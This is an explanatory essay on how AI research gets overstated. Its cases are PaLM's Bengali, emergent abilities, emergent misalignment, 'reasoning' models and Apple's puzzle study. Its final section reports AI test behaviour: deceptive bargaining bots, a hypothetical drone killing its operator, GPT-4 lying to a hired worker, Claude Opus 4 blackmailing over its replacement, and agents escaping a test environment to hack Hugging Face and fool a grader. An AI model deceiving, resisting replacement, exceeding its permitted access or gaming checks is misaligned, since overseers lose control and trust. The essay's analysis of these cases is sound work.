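The program didn't name the model, but it was PaLM. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at Hugging Face who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team, pointed out that Google's own paper lists Bengali in PaLM's training data. BuzzFeed News reported the share as 0.026%. PaLM's training text is usually put at about 780 billion tokens, so that share is roughly 200 million tokens, probably enough to fill hundreds of novels. Mitchell explained that prompting such a model in Bengali leads it to use the Bengali it has already learned.

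Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, asked what "all of Bengali" meant and how anyone had tested it. The broadcast gave no score or test conditions. It also didn't compare PaLM with a smaller model, so the example wouldn't have shown emergence in Wei's sense even if PaLM had never seen a word of Bengali.

Pichai had made a narrower claim at Google's 2022 developer conference. He said that PaLM had "never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English" and that nobody had explicitly taught it to translate. After the broadcast, a Google spokesperson told BuzzFeed News that the company had never claimed PaLM wasn't trained on Bengali, only that it wasn't trained to translate or answer questions.

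The narrower claim is that PaLM learned Bengali and English from separate texts and could still translate between them without being taught to. That would be an interesting result, but it is hard to verify because a huge collection of web text may well include pages in both languages. The broadcast instead said that PaLM hadn't been taught Bengali.

Pelley made the false statement in narration, and neither executive repeats it in the transcript. The program doesn't reveal whether someone at Google had told Pelley this or whether CBS misunderstood a more careful explanation. Later reports attributed it to Google anyway:

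- Asia News Network's *Google’s AI apparently learned Bangla without any training* (2023), a story from Dhaka's *Daily Star*, attributed the claim to Manyika and added that many experts at Google were "baffled and perplexed".
- At Futurism, Al-Sibai wrote that Manyika had "admitted" that the AI somehow learned a language on which it had not been trained.
- Virtualization Review (2023), a trade publication, reported that Google engineers were surprised to discover that their model "had taught itself a new language".
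- The headline of IBTimes UK's *Google's AI shocks engineers by learning new language without human assistance* made the surprise even stronger.

The transcript contains references to skills that nobody expected, but none to baffled or shocked engineers. The word "admitted", like "OpenAI admits", implies reluctance, but an AI that learns languages by itself would be excellent publicity. Mitchell argued that belief in such "magic" properties served Google's public relations goals. However, Manyika also explains next-word prediction in plain terms in the transcript and says of the chatbot Bard, "There's nobody there," which is some evidence against deliberate mystification.

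The story spread widely within days. The *Daily Star* and Virtualization Review articles appeared by April 21, and 60 Minutes' YouTube video, *The AI revolution* (2023), has had more than 4 million views. AIwire (2023) included the criticism in an article on April 19. Fox News also covered Mitchell's correction but gave Bengali's share of the data as 0.006%, less than a quarter of the figure in BuzzFeed News.

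"Taught itself" described Google DeepMind's soccer robots, which were in the same broadcast, better than it described PaLM. The robots spent about two weeks trying different moves and kept the ones that worked, though engineers had also used recordings of human movement to teach them how to move. PaLM had learned from text that people wrote, including text in Bengali.

Researchers sometimes use similar language about their own systems. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) cites a DeepMind paper that described a game-playing program as operating "without human knowledge", although the people who built it understood the game and its goals. A journalist who reads such papers could easily think "self-taught" is the technical term.

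### From "some" mirages to "just a mirage"

Schaeffer's team posted the first version of their paper on April 28, less than two weeks after the broadcast. News coverage soon made the paper's conclusion much broader. Vice's *Scary ‘Emergent’ AI Abilities Are Just a ‘Mirage’ Produced by Researchers* cited the Bengali story as an example of the thinking the paper overturned.

The paper examined whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow. It did not address Bengali, and the team had no access to PaLM. The Bengali story was wrong because of what was in the training data, which a change of metric would not have revealed.

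*AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), from Stanford's own AI research institute, HAI, went further. It dropped the question mark from the paper's title and concluded that "we don't need to worry about accidentally stumbling onto" artificial general intelligence, or AI with a broad range of human-like abilities. It quoted Schaeffer as saying that if such a system emerges, "we should be able to see it coming." The experiments on arithmetic, BIG-Bench and image recognition don't establish that, because even if progress is smooth on some metric, forecasters have to know in advance which metric to watch.

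The article also reported that 25 of 29 metrics showed no emergence, but the conference paper counts 39 metrics, with possible emergence on at most five. The article's figures may come from an earlier draft, and the difference doesn't change the argument.

Much of the exaggeration came from the researchers and their institution, as in the studies of health news. In an email to Vice, the researchers wrote that "there's no giant leap of capability". Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric", omitting the paper's qualifier "some".

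This exaggeration could make people too confident about safety. Suppose a cyberattack has ten steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. By the same arithmetic as in the table, a model that improves from 80% to 95% reliability per step will complete 60% of attacks instead of 11%. The improvement per step may be smooth, but the danger can still rise sharply because only completed attacks cause the full damage. The paper's advice to use continuous metrics for forecasting is sound, since someone who measured each step could have predicted the increase.

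A short account can keep the necessary qualification. Quanta Magazine, for example, wrote in an article's subtitle that emergent abilities develop gradually and predictably, "depending on how you measure them".

### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues, several of them at the nonprofit Truthful AI, posted a paper about an unexpected effect of fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a small set of examples. They called the effect "emergent misalignment". A model is aligned to the extent that its behavior fits human values and intentions. *Nature* published a later version of the paper in January 2026.

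The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The examples did not label the code as insecure. According to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Nature Asia's press release for the journal version, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

The model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that when researchers asked for three philosophical thoughts, the model replied that AI should enslave humans. When someone said she had had enough of her husband, it suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze.

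The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. It was about 20% on a selected set, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o, and 5.9% on a larger set. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as "broad (yet uneven)", which fits both figures.

A rate of 5.9% is still alarming in a model that people might ask for advice. If each answer had an independent 5.9% chance of being misaligned, someone who asked ten such questions would have a 46% chance of getting at least one misaligned answer.

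GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the effect less often than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini showed it only when the researchers asked for code. Other training data could also produce it, including numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. A team at Imperial College London fine-tuned models on bad medical, financial or sports advice and got malicious answers 40% of the time. Quanta Magazine compares this with Betley's 5.9% but doesn't say whether the two teams asked the same questions. The choice of questions alone had changed Betley's rate more than threefold.

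As a partial explanation, OpenAI reported that models seem to learn various "personas" in pre-training, and that fine-tuning on insecure code or incorrect medical advice can strengthen a misaligned one. Further fine-tuning could reverse the effect.

### How the press covered it

Many headlines attributed a character or desires to the model. BGR's *AI trained with faulty code turned into a murderous psychopath* (2025) is the most extreme. The Decoder's headline was *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler and want to harm humans*. The model had produced text praising Hitler and recommending violence, but even on the selected questions, about 80% of its answers weren't misaligned. Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, told Quanta Magazine that the models are "not coherent".

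The phrase "sloppy code" in Quanta Magazine's headline misleadingly suggests that ordinary careless programming could turn a model evil. Betley's team had trained the model to imitate a dataset of insecure code built for the purpose. In Science Media Centre's *“Bad behaviour” begets “bad behaviour” in AI*, Paul Röttger of the University of Oxford notes that fine-tuning on secure code and other harmless data practically never had this effect. He therefore expects emergent misalignment to occur only rarely by accident. The Quanta article itself is much more precise than its headline and gives both the 20% and the 5.9% figures.

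*Researchers trained AI models to write flawed code*, a *Fortune* article (Nolan, 2025), reported that the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, but didn't mention that this was on selected questions. Nolan attributed the figure to Evans, so the omission may have happened before the figure reached *Fortune*. The article did include the original model's 0% rate and noted that the results came from a research setting, not from ordinary use of AI apps.

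When the *Nature* version came out, one web page carried the press release with a summary by Mew, in *EXPERT REACTION*, directly above it. The release gave the 20% rate for "a specific set of unrelated questions", but the summary reported that the AI gave "poor responses" to unrelated questions 20% of the time. Leaving out that the questions were a specific set made the problem sound more common, and replacing "misaligned" with "poor" made it sound milder.

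Some of the experts' reassurances also have limits. Simon McCallum of Victoria University of Wellington said that this was "mostly not happening to public AI models". Röttger added that people with bad intentions could already make a model misbehave through fine-tuning, and that commercial providers filter fine-tuning requests. But anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights can be downloaded, and Betley's team found the effect in open models too. A small company that fine-tuned one on bad data might not test the model's answers to unrelated questions.

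### Four meanings of "emergent"

Brando Miranda, who co-wrote the mirage paper, told AIhub that emergence is hard to define cleanly because the word has been around in science for a while (AIhub, *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?*, 2024). In writing about AI, the word now has at least four meanings, and different evidence would count against each.

| Meaning | Claim | Evidence against it |
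|---|---|---|
| Appearing with scale | Small models lack the ability and larger ones have it. | A small model that can do the task |
| Unplanned | Developers didn't train the model to do it. | Examples of the task in the training data |
| Unexplained | Nobody knows how the model does it. | A mechanism that researchers have tested |
| Unpredictable | Nobody could have forecast it. | A correct forecast made in advance |

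An ability can be emergent in one of these senses but not in others. Researchers can partly explain how the Pythia models learned to continue a sequence, and larger models learned it more reliably. But nobody could predict when a particular training run would produce the ability. If Google's account is right, PaLM's translation from Bengali was unplanned, but the broadcast gave no evidence that it depended on scale.

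Emergent misalignment was unplanned, and the AI safety researchers Betley's team surveyed before publication rated the results as highly surprising. Its connection with scale is much weaker. Evans suggested that larger models might be more vulnerable. Röttger thought this was plausible but found the evidence unclear.

Public statements often combine several of these meanings. In 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the race to "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". Bender suspects that "emergent properties" has become a respectable way to say artificial general intelligence, which would add a fifth meaning.

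What "emergence" is taken to mean affects which precautions make sense. If harmful abilities appear with scale, developers should test each larger model before release. If they can be unplanned side effects of training, developers also need to test a model again after fine-tuning it, even on a narrow task. A rule about unexpected capabilities that applied only to larger models would not have covered Betley's result, because fine-tuning changed GPT-4o's behavior without making it larger.

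## How "reasoning" became a product name and then a disputed verdict

In 2022, researchers at Google found that large language models solved more math problems if they first wrote out their working. OpenAI and its rivals later trained models to do this at length and sold them as "reasoning" or "thinking" models. In June 2025, Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reported that these models failed completely on larger versions of some simple puzzles. Skeptics treated the result as evidence that AI can't reason, while a half-joking reply convinced other people that Apple was wrong.

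### A way to raise scores

In the original work on chain-of-thought prompting, Wei and colleagues used existing models. For most of their math tests, they put eight problems with worked solutions at the start of the prompt, then asked a new question. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, this more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models compared with a prompt that showed only the answers. On single-step problems, it helped very little or lowered the score. Models much smaller than 100 billion parameters wrote fluent but illogical solutions and scored lower than they did with answer-only prompts.

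One possible explanation was that writing more text gives a model more computation before it answers. To test this, the team had models replace the working with a row of dots, one for each character in the equation they needed. Scores were about the same as with no working. Putting the working after the answer didn't help either. So the content of the working seems to matter, and it has to come before the answer.

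The researchers also read 100 chains of thought from Google's LaMDA. Of the 50 that led to correct answers, 48 were sound and two reached the answer by coincidence. Of the 50 that led to wrong answers, 23 were almost correct, with a slip such as an arithmetic error or a missing step. The rest contained serious misunderstandings or were incoherent.

The paper's title says that this kind of prompting "elicits reasoning", but in the discussion of limitations the researchers leave open whether the network is actually "reasoning". Thais argues that researchers should describe what they measured, and shouldn't write that a model understands language when they mean that it scored well on a multiple-choice test. By that standard, "raises scores on math word problems" would be a more accurate title.

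### From technique to product

OpenAI published two posts about its o1 models on September 12, 2024. In the post for customers, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it had trained the models to spend more time thinking before they respond, "much like a person would". The technical post, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), describes the training as reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training makes the kinds of attempt that earn a reward more likely. For o1, the attempts are chains of thought.

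OpenAI gave few details of what it rewarded. Shojaee and colleagues note that DeepSeek's R1, which matched o1's performance, learned from rewards that a program can verify, such as whether the final answer to a math problem is correct. "Time spent thinking" is OpenAI's phrase for the computation a model uses while answering, most of which goes into writing a longer chain of thought. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* described the models more plainly, as an extension of the "think step by step" trick people had used in prompts for a couple of years.

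The two posts also present the same results differently. OpenAI told customers that GPT-4o solved 13% of the problems in a math exam and "the reasoning model" solved 83%. The technical post gives several scores for that exam, the 2024 AIME, a test for strong American high school students.

| Model | One answer per problem | Most common of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9% | 13% |
| o1-preview, released that day | 45% | 57% |
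| o1, still in development | 74% | 83% |

The figures in the customer post come from the last column, where each model had 64 attempts at every problem. The 83% is the score of a model that customers couldn't use yet. OpenAI mentioned "the next model update" two sentences earlier, but a quick reader could expect 83% from o1-preview, which solved 45% of the problems with one attempt at each. The customer post calls the AIME a qualifying exam for the International Mathematics Olympiad, while the technical post describes it as a qualifier for the USA Math Olympiad, which is an earlier stage.

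More surprisingly, OpenAI's comparison with PhDs was weaker in the customer post than in the technical post. OpenAI told customers that the coming model "performs similarly to PhD students" on difficult science questions. The technical post says o1 beat experts with PhDs, but adds that this doesn't make it "more capable than a PhD in all respects". The model got 93% of the physics questions right but only 65% of the chemistry questions. The customer post also warned that GPT-4o would be more capable "for many common cases" in the near term.

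News reports went a little further. Metz's (2024) Bloomberg story, which *Fortune* carried, opens by reporting that the model can perform "some human-like reasoning tasks", but the headline, *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning*, leaves out "some" and "tasks". Neither of OpenAI's posts contains the phrase "human-like reasoning", though both compare the model to a person thinking. Five days after the launch, GZERO Media (2024) asked whether "reasoning" was just "marketing-speak for more sophisticated pattern-matching".

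Competitors soon adopted the same vocabulary. Anthropic's February 2025 announcement, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, compares the model's design to the way humans use one brain for quick responses and deep reflection, and describes a mode in which the model "self-reflects before answering". A month later, Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 2.5* introduced Google's new "thinking models" and defined reasoning as "more than just classification and prediction", a definition that covers nearly everything a chatbot does. Google's *Gemini 2.5* update then added an "enhanced reasoning mode" called Deep Think. By then, "reasoning" also appeared in the EU's AI Act.

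For software developers, "thinking" had a more concrete meaning. In *Gemini 2.5*, Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick (2025) told them they could set a "thinking budget" to control how much the model "thinks", putting the verb in quotation marks. The budget limits how much text the model generates before its answer. Developers can measure and pay for that text without taking a view on whether the model has thoughts.

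People often assume that the reasoning text a chatbot displays is a record of its thoughts. OpenAI wrote that o1's chain of thought would let the company "read the mind" of the model, but only "assuming it is faithful and legible". Research has found that such text is an incomplete account, and Shojaee and colleagues cite studies in which the reasoning text and the final answer didn't match.

### Apple's puzzles

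Apple's team wanted to know how much of the improvement in reasoning models was real. They distrusted math exams because the problems may be in the training data. Human contestants did better on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, but the models the team tested did worse, which suggests the models had already seen some of the 2024 problems.

The comparison also depended on how much computation the models used. On an easier math test, ordinary models could match reasoning models if they used the same total number of tokens on several attempts and needed only one correct answer. On the AIME, the reasoning models stayed ahead, but it was unclear whether harder problems or the leaks explained this.

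With puzzles, the researchers could raise the difficulty one step at a time without changing the rules, and a simulator could check every move.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n discs from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one | 2^n − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a row with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
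| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a target pattern | Depends on the pattern |

The team mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek's R1 with V3, an ordinary model that has the same underlying network. The team also tested the accuracy of other reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and each made 25 attempts at every puzzle. None could run code.

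The results differed across three ranges of difficulty. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used less text. The reasoning models often found the solution early and then went on to explore wrong ones. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models were clearly better, though they usually tried several wrong solutions before finding the right one. On large puzzles, both kinds of model scored zero, so reasoning training had moved the point of failure to larger puzzles without removing it.

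As puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, the model wrote less reasoning instead of more, even though it had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help, although they then only had to follow it. Claude could make about 100 correct moves on a Tower of Hanoi with ten discs, but went wrong after about four moves in a River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11. The researchers suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seldom seen one.

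Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles are "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks" and may not reflect real-world problems or those that require a lot of knowledge. They had access to most of the models only through the companies' interfaces, so they couldn't look inside them. They also caution that in less structured fields nobody can check every step of a solution as a simulator does. But their conclusions are broader than these limits suggest, and their title, *The Illusion of Thinking*, is unqualified. They write that the models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds", and that current approaches may be running into fundamental barriers.

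### What the critics got right

Alex Lawsen of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, wrote the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Lawsen argued that many of the failures came from the design of the tests.

To move a stack of n discs, a player must move the top n − 1 discs to the spare peg, then the largest disc to its destination, then the n − 1 discs back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n discs take 2^n − 1 moves. Fifteen discs take 32,767. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, listing them would take about 328,000 tokens, five times the output limit, so even a model that made no mistakes would fail.

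Apple's team later dropped the puzzles with more than 12 discs. But the models started to fail at seven or eight discs, and eight discs take only 255 moves, or about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the failures come well before the token limit, and suggests that models cut their answers short on purpose. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

The Decoder reported a similar argument from Lawrence Chan of METR, a group that evaluates AI models. Chan considers it good judgment for a model to look for an alternative to thousands of error-prone steps. That behavior may well explain some failures on the largest puzzles, but it fits the eight-disc results less well. A model that had only stopped early would leave a short list of correct moves, whereas the eight-disc attempts usually contained a wrong move after about 40 correct ones.

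Small error rates compound over a long answer, as they do in the tests behind some emergent abilities. If a model had a 99% chance of getting each move right, with independent errors, it would solve a five-disc puzzle 73% of the time, an eight-disc puzzle 8% of the time and a ten-disc puzzle almost never.

Compounding probably isn't the whole explanation. Claude was almost perfect with five discs, but with ten it often made its first error around move 100. A constant error rate would be hard to square with both results, so Claude seems to have become less reliable per move as the puzzle grew. Shojaee and colleagues also ran R1 with the randomness in its word choice switched off, and it solved none of the eight-disc puzzles, compared with 18% with the randomness on. That test rules out unlucky word choices as the main cause, but it doesn't rule out mistakes the model makes consistently.

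The team's most embarrassing error was counting unsolvable River Crossing puzzles as model failures. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle cannot be solved. The team removed these puzzles from the revised paper, with the understated explanation that "the puzzle dynamics shift considerably" at that size. The correction affects only the largest puzzles. Most of the models had already failed with three pairs, a solvable version.

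The Blocks World prompt required the shortest solution, but the checker accepted any valid one. A computer can find a good solution fairly easily, but finding the shortest is much harder in general. Lawsen argues that a model following its instructions might have wasted effort on a search that couldn't improve its score. Apple's team doesn't address this in its published answers to critics.

Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, rather than list the moves themselves. They nearly always succeeded, in fewer than 5,000 tokens, although he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that this program is a textbook exercise that the models have probably seen. They compare the task to a math exam in which students have to integrate by hand, even though software could do it instantly.

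Chan asks why anyone should judge the language model alone when products like ChatGPT come with tools for running code. The answer depends on the purpose of the test. A company choosing software should test the whole product. Researchers who want to know whether a model can follow a long procedure by itself have to remove the tools, and they should say so whenever they report the result.

These corrections still leave Apple with a solid finding that several reasoning models from early 2025, working without tools, failed on solvable puzzles whose answers would easily have fitted within the limit. The evidence for a "fundamental" barrier was always weaker, because it came from four puzzles and a few models.

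### The joke that people cited

The first version of Lawsen's reply listed "C. Opus" as an author, referring to Claude Opus, the Anthropic model that did most of the writing. In a later version, Lawsen explains that Claude deserved to be first author but the preprint site's rules don't allow it.

Early readers took the paper at face value. On June 13, 2025, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Did Apple researchers overstate “The Illusion of Thinking” in reasoning models* (2025) answered the question in its title with "Opus, Lawsen think so", treating the model's view as expert opinion. The article listed C. Opus as affiliated with Anthropic and noted that the name might refer to the company's model. Three days later, Fudzilla's *Apple’s AI paper gets push-back from other boffins* (2025) presented Lawsen as a "top boffin" who had taken Apple's claims apart with surgical precision.

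By then, Lawsen had explained that the paper was a joke. *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral* (Kellogg, 2025) quotes him as saying he realised he had "messed up" when a researcher told him that conference reviewers regularly see submissions of about this quality. What he had intended as "obvious satire" therefore looked to many people like ordinary research.

The first version made the serious mistake of assuming that a model had to write out the full list of moves again at every step of its reasoning. On that assumption, a model would run out of room at about seven discs, very close to where the models Apple tested failed, and the output limit would explain nearly everything. Without that assumption, the limit is 12 or 13 discs and explains very little, so anyone who cited the first version as a refutation was relying on its weakest part.

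Many commenters already knew that AI makes errors, so they assumed that Claude had hallucinated the mistake. According to Lawsen, a person who reviewed the draft had suggested it, and Claude's version of that passage had used the more sensible assumption.

Once the paper was known to be a joke, dismissing it became another oversimplification. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, called it "an error-ridden joke" and complained that AI enthusiasts were using it to save face. He was right that it didn't refute Apple's paper. But the River Crossing puzzles in Apple's paper really were impossible, and Apple's team changed the paper accordingly. Kellogg included both facts in a post of a few lines, describing a joke paper that "contained real legit problems with the Apple paper".

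### "AI can't reason"

Apple's findings also became simpler as they spread. Fudzilla's summary was that reasoning models collapse "when asked to do anything clever", which leaves out the puzzles of medium difficulty, where reasoning training helped. The Decoder reported that skeptics saw the paper as confirmation that these systems can't do real reasoning. Willison (2025), in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, was less impressed and compared the paper to the many trick questions that expose failings in language models, though he thought it was more thorough.

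The shortest version, "AI can't reason", leaves out which models failed, how large the puzzles were, and that the models had no tools. It also presents a result about models from early 2025 as a permanent fact about AI.

That version is false. By late 2026, AI had produced computer-checked proofs of several famous open problems. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The announcement, in Willison's *330 posts tagged “claude”*, describes the proof as a discovery made "working with Claude". The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

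A model that produces a long, valid argument for something nobody had proved before passes any reasonable test of reasoning based on what a model can do. Claude couldn't have copied the proof from its training data, because none existed.

Some people define reasoning by the process inside the system instead. On that view, even an impressive proof doesn't settle whether a system reasons, and neither do Apple's puzzles. A person who loses track halfway through a 255-move puzzle can still reason, so failing at one shows little about the process. Chan argued in 2025 that the choice between real thinking and memorization was too simple, since people also rely on learned shortcuts, as when they catch a ball without solving equations.

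The proofs are also strong evidence against the suggestion that reasoning models were close to a fundamental barrier. Someone could still argue that the barrier applies to a model working alone, without tools, and that newer systems get around it, but this claim is much narrower than the one that spread in 2025.

A later model's success in mathematics doesn't change Apple's results for the particular models and puzzles it tested, such as how many discs Claude 3.7 Sonnet could move. It also doesn't show that newer models would pass the same test, because proving a theorem and carrying out hundreds of routine steps without a mistake are different skills. To find out whether the weakness persists, researchers would have to give the solvable puzzles to current models under the same conditions.

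The Riemann proof could mislead people in the opposite direction if they conclude that a chatbot's reasoning no longer needs checking. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to a quotation in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Lean, a program that checks proofs, would have rejected any invalid step. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax return usually has neither a specialist to guide it nor a program to check the answer.

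## When behaviour in tests is reported as intention

A test shows what a model did under certain conditions. People who retell the result often add a reason, such as that the model wanted to survive or turned against its makers. Retellings of four well-known stories from 2017 to 2025 added a motive or left out part of the set-up. A fifth case, from July 2026, is different because AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) did hack another company. People disagree mainly about whether to attribute the hack to the agents or to OpenAI.

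### Facebook's bargaining chatbots

In a June 2017 paper, Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook described chatbots that negotiate. Two chatbots had to divide a few books, hats and balls, and each item could be worth more points to one than to the other. The chatbots first learned from thousands of negotiations between people. Then they practised against each other, and training reinforced whatever earned more points.

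The chatbots' points depended only on the deal they reached, so they gained nothing by writing proper English. When both kept learning, their messages degenerated into lines like "balls have zero to me to me to me". The researchers wanted chatbots that could bargain with people, so they kept one of the pair fixed while the other learned.

By the end of July, news outlets were running headlines that Facebook's engineers had panicked and shut down the chatbots for inventing their own language. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible". He pointed out that changing the settings of an experiment isn't the same as shutting down an AI. Several outlets then debunked the story.

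The paper does make a different claim that sounds like intention. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the chatbots had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design". The chatbots sometimes showed interest in an item that was worth nothing to them, then gave it up as a "concession". "Deceive" here describes a tactic that earned points by misleading the other side. This would matter much more than garbled English to anyone who had to bargain with such a system.

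### The Air Force's imaginary drone

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. He described training a drone in simulation to destroy missile sites, with a human operator approving each strike. In his account, the drone earned points for destroying sites, so when the operator refused permission, it killed the operator. After being trained not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to stop it.

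The society's conference summary called this a "simulated test". In early June, news outlets reported in headlines that an AI drone had gone rogue and killed its operator in a simulation. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he "mis-spoke", and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military.

Reporters hadn't exaggerated much here, because Hamilton had told the story in the past tense, as something the Air Force had done. But a reporter who asked for details of the test would have found that there were none.

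The thought experiment makes sense. Suppose each destroyed site earns 10 points, and the operator forbids five of ten strikes. A drone that obeys gets 50 points and one that silences the operator gets 100, so silencing the operator scores higher unless the penalty for it is at least 50 points. This shows that the scoring rule has a loophole, but not that a real system would find it, as many people inferred from the word "simulation". Someone who read only the denial could make the opposite mistake and conclude that the danger was invented too.

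### GPT-4 and the hired worker

OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4 describes a test by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR. The model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and the worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. The researchers had told the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should make up an excuse and not reveal that it was a robot. It then told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

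News stories reported that GPT-4 had hired a person and tricked them, but most left out how much help the model had. In a fuller account published within days, the Alignment Research Center, which ran the test, explained that the model couldn't browse the web, so a researcher carried out its steps on TaskRabbit. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later pointed out that a person had also suggested using the site.

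The system card's wording contributed to this. It says that "the model messages a TaskRabbit worker" without mentioning that a researcher typed the messages. It does report the center's overall conclusion that the early version of GPT-4 was ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources on its own, but retellings of the story rarely included that reassuring result.

The omitted help matters a lot to the claim that GPT-4 could hire someone by itself. It matters less to the claim that GPT-4 lied, since neither account indicates that anyone told it to. A careful retelling would still report the lie but would not say that GPT-4 acted on its own.

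### Claude and the blackmailed engineer

In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It received emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Its instructions told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. When the emails described the replacement as more capable but with the same values, Claude threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs.

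Anthropic had deliberately left the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When it had more options, it strongly preferred milder ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The 84% figure therefore does not estimate how often Claude would blackmail someone in ordinary use.

TechCrunch's headline was "Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline", and the BBC's was "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed". Both articles explained that the company in the test was fictional. But someone who saw only the headlines could easily think the model had threatened Anthropic's own engineers when they tried to shut it down.

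There was no factual error to retract. A month later, Anthropic published a larger study that supplied much of the missing context. The study tested 16 models from several developers in similar scenarios, and many also resorted to blackmail. The company stressed that the scenarios were artificial and that it had seen no such behaviour in real use.

The follow-up study gives some evidence against critics who thought the set-up was so theatrical that the model was simply playing its part. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed 55% of the time when it wrote that it believed the situation was real, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that it was probably in a test. This doesn't settle the question, because what a model writes about its beliefs is not a reliable record of them. But if models behave better when they recognize a test, an obviously artificial scenario could make a model look safer than it is.

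### "Rogue", "civilization" and "negligence"

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

"Rogue" quickly became a standard word for the models' behaviour. The Associated Press used it in the headline *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) opens by reporting that a model "went rogue", and Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, wrote of "rogue OpenAI models". The word suggests disobedience, but the OpenAI statement quoted by the Associated Press describes something more like excessive zeal, with the AI going to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal".

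The most detailed evidence on this comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning.

The agents were trying to get a passing score, the goal OpenAI had given them. But their instructions allowed only one way of getting it, and many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Calling the agents "rogue" is accurate in that they broke the rules, but it obscures the fact that their goal came from OpenAI.

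Early expert comments misdescribed the test in different ways. The AI had ignored some of its instructions, but Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told the Associated Press that it hadn't gone rogue, because it "followed specific instructions". Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University compared the test to locking a student in a room with the instruction "Do bad things", which makes the agents' orders sound much broader than they were.

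Shea-Blymyer also said that the agent had gone to steal the answer key. Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents seemed more interested in learning how the automatic grader worked so that they could fool it. They had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It listed the grader as the main interest of about 60 agents, and solutions or other agents' work as the main interest of about 30. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives often overlap.

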